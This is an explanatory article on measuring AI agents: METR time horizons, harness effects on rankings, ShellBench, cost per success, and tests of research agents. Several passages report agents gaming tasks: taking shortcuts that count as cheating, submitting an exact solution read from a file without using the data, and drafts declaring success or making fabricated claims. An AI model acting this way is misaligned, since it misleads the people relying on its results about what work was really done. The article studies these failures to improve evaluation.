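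METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest is the most useful to someone who wants to delegate work, because an agent that cheats hasn't done the work. But it may understate what the model can do, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut, so someone assessing whether a model is dangerous would have to take the higher figures more seriously.

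### Is a 50% success rate useful?

Few people would delegate important work to an agent that fails half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, which it says would require many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, because the 50% and 80% trends are so close.

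That reply addresses the horizon's growth rate but not its length. For Opus 4.6, extending the logistic curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon gives about ten minutes. Neither figure was measured, and the difference between them shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a task an agent can complete reliably.

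### Tidy tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so unrealistic that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: software can grade every task, none requires working with other agents, few involve scarce resources, and a single mistake is penalized in very few. That last gap would be serious for an airline whose agent can pay the wrong customer.

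METR accepts most of this. It says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, that agents did worse on the messier ones, and that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. It adds that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. It found exponential growth there too, but with horizons at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

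The November update includes more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Records of real work point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

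| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which puts their horizon far below a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He concludes that the charts badly mislead people about current abilities and future growth.

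He has a strong case on current abilities, though part of the gap comes from how people estimate the time. METR's times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. If a task would take three hours for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code and ten for a newcomer, METR would count it as a ten-hour task.

Naam's case for much slower growth is weaker. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete at those fairly low success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam's claim concerns tasks completed at an 80% success rate between June and October, so both findings could be right.

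### How good are the human times?

Witkin also criticises METR for timing a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR confirms that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It thinks the times it recorded are probably longer than an expert who knew the project would need.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such problems matter. METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that doubles every task's length, for example,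 also doubles every agent's horizon, so it does not change the growth rate.

An error that affects only the long tasks could distort the measured growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, and has asked METR for the data. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth could be faster than the chart shows.

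Marcus's more basic objection is that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty for a machine. Some tasks that take a person hours are easy for software, and some that take seconds are hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, finds that human time is nonetheless a good guide to which tasks are difficult for agents, although the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. This supports using human time for METR's software tasks but is not evidence about other kinds of work.

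### Which decisions the horizon can inform

The horizon is best suited to questions about the pace of progress. Governments and AI companies can use it to judge how soon the tests they rely on will become too easy, or when agents may be able to do work they consider dangerous. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, shows one careful way to project the horizon. It fits separate trends from 2019 and 2023, leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, and estimates when each trend will reach a working day, week, month or year. Its ranges account for the choice of models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks, so they are probably too narrow.

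The time horizon is less useful for judging whether an agent is worth its cost. For that, METR has proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Human contributors spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best model was better value than a person only on small budgets.

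A company deciding what to delegate should measure the horizon on its own work. It could time its staff on a sample of recent jobs, run the agent several times on each, and find the job length at which the agent's success rate falls below the level the company needs. The airline would learn little from this, because its staff can handle most refund requests in minutes. Whether an agent gets a request right depends mainly on the policy and the customer, so the airline should group its test results by type of request rather than by how long requests take staff.

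## Comparing agents: the model and the software around it

An evaluator who compares agents must first decide whether to rank models or complete systems. An airline that buys a finished support agent gets the model and harness together, so it needs to know which complete system does best. An airline that has built its own harness and changes the model every few months needs to compare models. It can use published scores for this only if the models rank in the same order from one harness to another.

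The same results can answer one of these questions and not the other. Suppose two models each run in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Model B | 60% | 70% | 65% |

If each score comes from thousands of tasks, Model A in Harness 1 is clearly the best of the four systems. But the results don't show which model is better, and testing on more tasks wouldn't help.

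The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The paper notes that researchers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances in a model.

The gap between harnesses was even wider for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve in full. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the one to use when comparing Astra with other companies' models in the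 same harness.

### Separating the model from everything else

Generalizability theory is a branch of statistics that splits the variation in test scores by its source, such as the people who took the test, the questions and the examiners. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to 22 agent benchmarks. Nine come from HAL, the Princeton-led leaderboard, and these supply the main results: 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 harnesses. (A model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.)

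They estimate how much each of these sources, or *variance components*, contributes:

- **Model:** some models do better across all tasks and harnesses.
- **Harness:** some harnesses help every model.
- **Task:** some tasks are harder for every agent.
- **Model and task:** a model may be unusually good or bad at a particular task.
- **Harness and task:** a harness may suit a particular task.
- **Model and harness:** a model may suit a particular harness.
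- **The rest:** this includes the luck of a single run.

For someone ranking models, only the first component is signal. A hard task or a helpful harness does no harm to the ranking if every model faces it, because it shifts all of them equally. The components that can change the order are the ones that affect some models more than others. With T tasks and H harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is:

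R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model and task)/T + V(model and harness)/H + V(rest)/(T × H)]

Here V is the variance from each source, on a log-odds scale. R, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the average scores they would get over all tasks and harnesses of the same kind.

Suppose the variances are 1 for model, 2 for model and task, 1 for model and harness, and 4 for the rest. The formula then gives:

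| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.82 |

Going from 50 tasks to 150 barely helps, because extra tasks don't reduce the advantage that some models get from these two harnesses. Using the same 300 runs to test 50 tasks on each of six harnesses helps far more.

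An evaluator who is ranking complete systems counts the effects of the harness and its fit with the model as signal, because both are part of the product. If the harness variance is 0.5 and the variance from the interaction between harness and task is 2, the ranking from the original 50 tasks and two harnesses has a reliability of 0.94.

The real benchmarks show the same contrast. Reliability is between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed systems and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models:

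| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
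| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The best benchmark for ranking models, CORE-Bench Hard, has only 45 tasks, while the worst, Online-Mind2Web, has 300. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would improve the model ranking by at most 0.10.

The individual figures for models are rough, because two or three harnesses are too few to measure precisely how much the choice of harness matters. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two harnesses agree on the order of the models. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Low reliability doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is flawed, because nearly equal models are hard to rank even with a good test.

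High reliability doesn't make a ranking correct, because a ranking distorted by leaked test tasks can still be perfectly repeatable. The τ-bench data cover all 50 airline tasks, including the 24 faulty ones. They also include results from a harness that shows the model worked examples. This appears to be the harness whose results the HAL team discarded because the examples contained test tasks.

The scores are less reliable than the rankings, and for several benchmarks their reliability is close to zero. An airline that requires a score of 90%, for example, should be wary of applying that threshold to a published score obtained with someone else's harness.

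Pooling several benchmarks ranks models more reliably than enlarging one. With the total number of tasks held constant, spreading them over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the ranking's projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on one kind of work then counts for less. Pooling also saves money, since about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of runs.

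This only helps someone who wants a general ranking. The airline would gain little from adding competitive programming to its test.

Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled ranking against four outside benchmarks. Its agreement with them averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking based on a simple average of scores. On this scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three of the four comparisons used only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive.

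### ShellBench: everyday tasks in five harnesses

HAL's data have many gaps because nobody ran most of the possible combinations of model, harness and benchmark. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly all of its possible combinations. It tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level. It left out one of the 60 model-harness pairings because that pairing would have required changes to the harness. The other 59 produced 53,100 runs.

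The tasks come from about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. Software grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote short scenarios for 233 coherent groups. Developers then built a workspace for each task, typically with around 188 files, including emails, calendars, receipts and chat logs. Some files are out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing emails. Two people checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task.

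Ten tasks have code tests. For the other 90, a judge applies 721 yes-or-no criteria, 340 for correctness and 381 for safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. A run fails if it misses any criterion.

In one task, Zainab needs a restaurant for four people after work. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but a newer email says it is closed for a private event. A Thai restaurant has a table, but at its more distant branch. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. Kesar Kitchen has confirmed a booking that suits everyone, and a voucher keeps it within the usual budget. The agent has to write a short note that recommends one place, rules out the close alternatives, and names "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call".

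Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name all the required sources, and they received the same grade as a note that sent the guests to a closed restaurant. The criterion is defensible in principle, since the files were part of the request, but it requires five of them, and a reasonable person might have thought that only two or three were decisive. The task's 29% pass rate is a poor guide to how often an agent would choose a suitable restaurant for Zainab.

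This affects the whole benchmark, because 77 of the tasks have criteria about naming sources. Removing these criteria and those about outdated information raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.5% to 74.7%. The order of the models hardly changed. Among the five harnesses, OpenAI's Codex moved from fourth to first, but the gap between the best and the worst was small both before (2.4 points) and after (3.0 points).

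The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the 12 models tested. Several of the researchers also maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. To check the judge, people graded a sample of criteria without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 89.9% of 278 decisions. They agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Because grading was all-or-nothing, one wrong fail could make a good run fail overall. Nobody compared the judge with people on whole submissions. When it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

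The repeated attempts show how far the results depend on the task. The table compares the measured figures with those for an imaginary agent that has the same chance of success on every attempt at every task:

| | All 59 pairings, measured | Same chance every time | GPT-6 Astra, measured | Same chance every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| pass@3 | 61.2% | 82.8% | 75.1% | 94.7% |
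| pass^3 | 28.2% | 8.8% | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Some of the difference in the figures for all pairings comes from averaging strong and weak models, but Astra's own results show the same pattern. When Astra attempted a task three times, it passed all three about 49% of the time, failed all three 25% of the time, and had mixed results in the remaining 26%. Trying again therefore helps much less often than Astra's success rate suggests.

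Overall, 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion, meaning they did something that the rubric prohibits. The share was lower, at 9.9%, among runs that met every correctness criterion (2,589 of 26,151). In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

Some of these "safety" failures are omissions. Among the tasks the researchers plan to publish, the criterion agents failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that doesn't mention the child fails it.

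### When the harness changes the result

Koc and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness had little effect. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the harness averages differ by only 2.4 points, while the models' averages range from 18.8% to 62.5%. Individual models moved much more. These are the five with the highest scores:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code | Highest minus lowest |
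|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 11.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 54.1% | 9.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% | 17.9 |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% | 2.4 |

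The averages are close partly because gains and losses cancel out. Claude Code had the lowest score for Astra and Sol but the highest for several weaker models.

Some of the largest gaps between harnesses come partly from runs that left no files. Meta's Muse Wonder Full left none in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, which made those runs certain to fail. Among the runs that did leave files, its pass rate was about 47%. Excluding the runs without files shrinks its gap between harnesses from 18 points to 11, and Gemini's from nearly 10 points to about 4. A developer might be able to fix this kind of fault quickly, so it is weak evidence of how well the model and harness would work together afterwards. Missing files don't explain Astra's and Sol's results, since only about 1% of their Claude Code runs left none.

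ShellBench and the HAL analysis compared different sets of models, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about how much the harness matters. ShellBench includes small, cheap models as well as the best ones. GPT-6 Luna scored 18.8% and Astra 62.5%, a gap so wide that Astra would score higher with almost any harness. The model accounts for 95.7% of the variation in scores among all 11 models, but only 65.6% among the best five.

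A rough calculation based on generalizability theory and ShellBench's published figures puts the reliability of a ranking from a single harness at about 0.95 for all 11 models and about 0.73 for the top five. The calculation leaves out the choice of tasks. The top three models have averages within 1.1 points of each other and show no sign of a difference that holds across harnesses. The choice of harness therefore matters when comparing the leading models, but can mostly be ignored when comparing a strong model with a weak one.

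Other studies also find that harnesses have small effects on average. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, finds that harnesses shift the average score by less than one point, while the models' averages span 27 points. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the source of Hardy and colleagues' other 13 benchmarks, the range of model effects is 5.2 times that of harness effects. A particular pairing of model and harness could still show a large effect.

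A difference between two harnesses may also be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested this by rerunning coding agents with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, moving a model to another harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same agent a second time. With 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

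Liu and Han did find some effects too large to dismiss. With one model, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two other harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of those same harnesses. They also cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so part of a "harness effect" can come from the quality of the evaluator's own set-up.

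The largest reversal comes from *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the Pi harness, Claude solved 19 and Astra solved 38. Each agent had only one scored run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, but its 19-task deficit in Pi is hard to explain as luck.

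The study's logs show how such gaps may arise. Pi sets no time limit on a command unless the model requests one, as Astra usually did. Across two benchmarks, 34 runs in Pi got stuck on a final command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 48 runs in which the model Kimi K3 kept sending an incomplete edit command.

Harness faults have more time to do damage in long runs. Terminal-Bench allows up to eight hours per task, whereas a typical ShellBench run takes about one to three minutes. But run length can't be the whole explanation, because *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks and found that they ranked in the same order in all three harness settings.

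The airline would probably learn most from *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested whether four models follow banking conduct rules. Of the four, one model complied most often when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% of cases) and least often when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The paper describes its evidence that harness effects differ between models as suggestive, not conclusive, and the models' scores overlap. The evidence is still a good reason for the airline to test its shortlisted models in its own harness, with the policy supplied exactly as it will be in service.

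### Cost per success

A fair comparison also has to include cost. *Cost per success* is the total spent on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. The table applies this to ShellBench's estimates, which use list prices and leave out the cost of grading. The last column adds $1 per run for a person to check the result, which would pay for about two minutes of work at $30 an hour:

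| Model | Pass rate | Cost per run | Cost per success | Cost per success with a $1 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | $0.014 | $0.07 | $5.39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | $0.054 | $0.14 | $2.65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | $0.31 | $1.94 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | $1.34 | $2.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | $1.76 | $3.36 |

Luna, the weakest model, is the cheapest per success if checking is left out. When checking is included, Luna becomes the most expensive of the five, because someone has to read more than five of its results to find a good one, and Sol becomes the cheapest. Neither column includes the harm from mistakes that nobody catches. A single wrong refund could cost the airline more than thousands of runs.

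The harness can change the cost more than it changes the score. Astra passed 65.3% of runs in Pi at $0.60 per run, and 62.4% in OpenClaw at $1.94 per run, which works out at $0.92 and $3.11 per success. On Terminal-Bench 4, the costs Li and colleagues report for Astra come to about $8 per solved task in Pi and $38 in DeepSeek's harness. The size of the gap also depends on the model. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

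### Equal budgets

Scores also depend on how much reasoning effort the evaluator allows each agent. In ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest reasoning effort and 48.9% at its highest. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 38.3% to 52.9%. Opus was ahead at every matching level, but comparing Sonnet at its highest effort with Opus at its lowest would put Sonnet more than ten points ahead. More effort doesn't always help, since Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell by four points.

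It is better to give every agent the same limit on money or time per task than to match effort labels because, as Li and colleagues note, "high" effort need not mean the same amount of reasoning in two harnesses. It is also better to repeat the test at several limits. A company would choose limits close to what it is willing to pay. Someone assessing whether a model is dangerous should include much higher limits, because a determined attacker may spend more than an ordinary customer.

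An equal budget can also pay for extra attempts. One Astra run costs about as much as six Sol runs, so an evaluator could allow Sol six tries. That would be fair for code with thorough tests, but less so for the dinner task, where Zainab would have to read six notes and decide which one to trust.

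## Testing agents on whole research projects

A research project can take months of choosing a question, designing and running experiments, deciding whether the results answer it, and starting again if they don't. Tests of research agents differ mainly in how much of this work they leave to the agent. In the easiest tests, the agent is given working code and has to produce a known result. In harder ones, it has to work without the code or beat a set score, and in the hardest it has to answer a question that nobody has answered. Agents now do very well on the easiest tests. On the hardest, they can do most of the practical work but have not yet met the standards of the researchers who set the questions.

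### Reproducing a published result

In *CORE-Bench* (2024), agents rerun the code from published papers. It began with 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent built for the benchmark scored 60% at the easiest of three levels. At the hardest level, agents get the code and data but have to work out how to install and run the code. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported scores of 33.3% for GPT-4.1 and 26.7% for GPT-5 at that level in 2025.

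The benchmark's own harness turned out to be limiting agents' scores. When Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead, it did far better. The leaderboard's team checked his results, fixed some grading errors, and then declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then searched the agents' logs for undeserved passes and fails. They found errors in 15 of the hardest tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer the agent could read from a file without running the code. Scores stayed high after they corrected these faults. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the new version, and five other agents missed only one. Two agents also solved all 19 tasks in a separate set, drawn mostly from engineering and physics.

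The agents underestimated this success. In repeated trials, they passed 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32%. Someone who relied on those ratings would have rechecked a great deal of correct work. Even so, in a small randomised trial with 20 papers, people who worked with an agent took about half as long. A fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished, so the true saving was probably larger.

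CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to run. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues dropped that condition in *RECLAIM* (2026). They took 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main venues for machine-learning research, and grouped them by what their authors had released. For each paper, they chose one result for the agent to reproduce, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of images, and set a limit on computing time. A model then graded each run from its logs and output files.

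| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

None of the four models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best current agents may do better. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time, so a lack of time was rarely the obstacle. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the paper's method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

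For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long replication effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. The papers and conditions were different, but it suggests that missing code alone doesn't explain a rate of 15%. (PaperBench, an earlier test, also withholds the code. It covers 20 papers and gives partial credit using rubrics that the papers' authors helped to write.)

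### Improving a measured score

Other tests give the agent a score to improve. MLE-bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and compares the agent's results with those of human entrants. In PostTrainBench, the agent has a limited time to train a small language model to answer questions better. On such tasks, the agent can try a change, keep it if the score improves, and repeat.

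Agents have had some of their best research results this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR's trial of similar work, which compared agents with people on cost, was less favorable to the agents.

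An agent can also go wrong by pursuing a good score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to learn from data how to solve certain equations. A file accompanying one equation stated the exact solution, so the agent submitted that formula without ever opening the training data. Its error was close to zero. The mathematics was correct, but this was cheating in the sense used earlier.

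Another agent in the same study worked honestly but focused on the wrong sub-problem. Its overall score was the average of its scores on six sub-problems, and one score of −12.1 was pulling the average down. The agent correctly identified this in its log. But after one failed attempt to fix it, the agent returned to a sub-problem on which it already beat the reference method. It raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which moved the average only from −2.03 to −1.96.

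### Peer review as a test

Several teams have submitted AI-written papers to conferences and used the reviewers' decisions as the test. The best-known example is The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana. Its second version produced three papers for a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Researchers helped the system by picking three promising ideas from the 40 it had generated, according to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026).

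An acceptance like this shows that a system can write a paper that reviewers like, but not how often it does. Acceptance also depends partly on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would produce at least one acceptance 89% of the time. A developer who announced only that success would be reporting pass@10 as if it were pass@1.

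Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference, required an AI system as the first author of every paper. It accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including one by Trehan and Chopra's system, which reported that a proposed way to detect attempts to get round a model's safety training does not work. A human expert and two of the three AI reviewers gave this paper a borderline accept. The third gave it a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses, although the human had criticised its limited scope and weak comparisons. The paper also passed the organisers' code audit. This is better evidence than the reviews, because reviewers rarely check whether the experiments were run as described.

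AI reviewers have been too generous in other studies as well. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a system whose papers received an average score of 6.1 out of 10 from language models and 3.8 from people. For another system, the share of papers judged comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model judged them. In a third study, an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 45 AI-written papers. People then reviewed those ten, and 59% of their reviews identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

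### One success in four attempts

Trehan and Chopra also published what happened to the projects that failed. In their system, six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the work from generating ideas to outlining the paper, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. They began with more than 135 papers as source material and selected four ideas for full projects. One project failed during the experiments, and two more failed during the evaluation of the results. The fourth became the Agents4Science paper.

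They identified six recurring failures:

| Failure | Example from the projects |
|---|---|
| Falling back on habits from training | The agent skipped a search for the latest version of a library and installed a familiar one |
| Drifting from the plan | When training stalled after 1% of its steps, the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one |
| Losing track over a long project | The agent made up new experimental settings instead of using those in the plan |
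| Declaring success too soon | Drafts claimed to be the first work in a field, whatever the results |
| Too little knowledge of the field | The agent went on testing a hypothesis although its baseline performed 95% below the established level |
| Poor scientific judgement | The agent ran an experiment with only one random starting point |

The successful project needed more help than its conference form suggests. On the form, Trehan and Chopra rated the design, experiments and writing as at least 95% AI. But they also describe two rounds of editing with Claude Code, one to tone down exaggerated claims, and say that some meaningless output went unflagged until a person intervened. The study covered only four projects and ran each once, so it can show types of failure but not how common they are.

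### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test that was as open-ended as real research but harder to pass by luck. In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and its authors grade the result. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether a language model's "personality" can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other is about how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data, without raising false alarms when the data changes harmlessly. The questions given to the agents were written to avoid hinting at promising approaches.

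Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness, had six days for each project, with its own computer, internet access, $3,000 to spend on model use and separate credits for running experiments. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by 24 hours and to ask for clearer writing. The researchers who wrote the two original papers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

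The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, dense writing and the lack of an original contribution. The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

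Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five failures: poor judgement about what counts as publishable research, uncreative responses to problems, reluctance to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and forgotten instructions. The logs show that the personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction afterwards. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

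To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset to work with, but it showed nearly all the same failures. It had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two projects are far too few to estimate how often agents can do such research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. They were also co-authors of the study, and its core team discloses that some members doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team reduced these problems by publishing the reviews and, where possible, the logs. The agents' papers fell well short of a top conference's standard, but nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days, so the results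 don't show how the papers compare with what a person could do in that time.

### Follow-up studies that scientists proposed

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested more agents on more questions. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also set the conditions a successful study had to meet. The agents received these conditions in advance, along with the original paper, code and data. They had no time limit, and the harness restarted them up to five times if they stopped before they considered the work complete.

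Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none of the submissions was valid. To be valid, a submission had to pass every criterion in three groups: integrity (for example, the numbers had to match the logs), completeness, and the scientist's standard for success.

| Model in the agent | Passed integrity | Complete | Met the scientist's standard | Individual research criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
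| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 80% |
| Six other models | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 44–71% |

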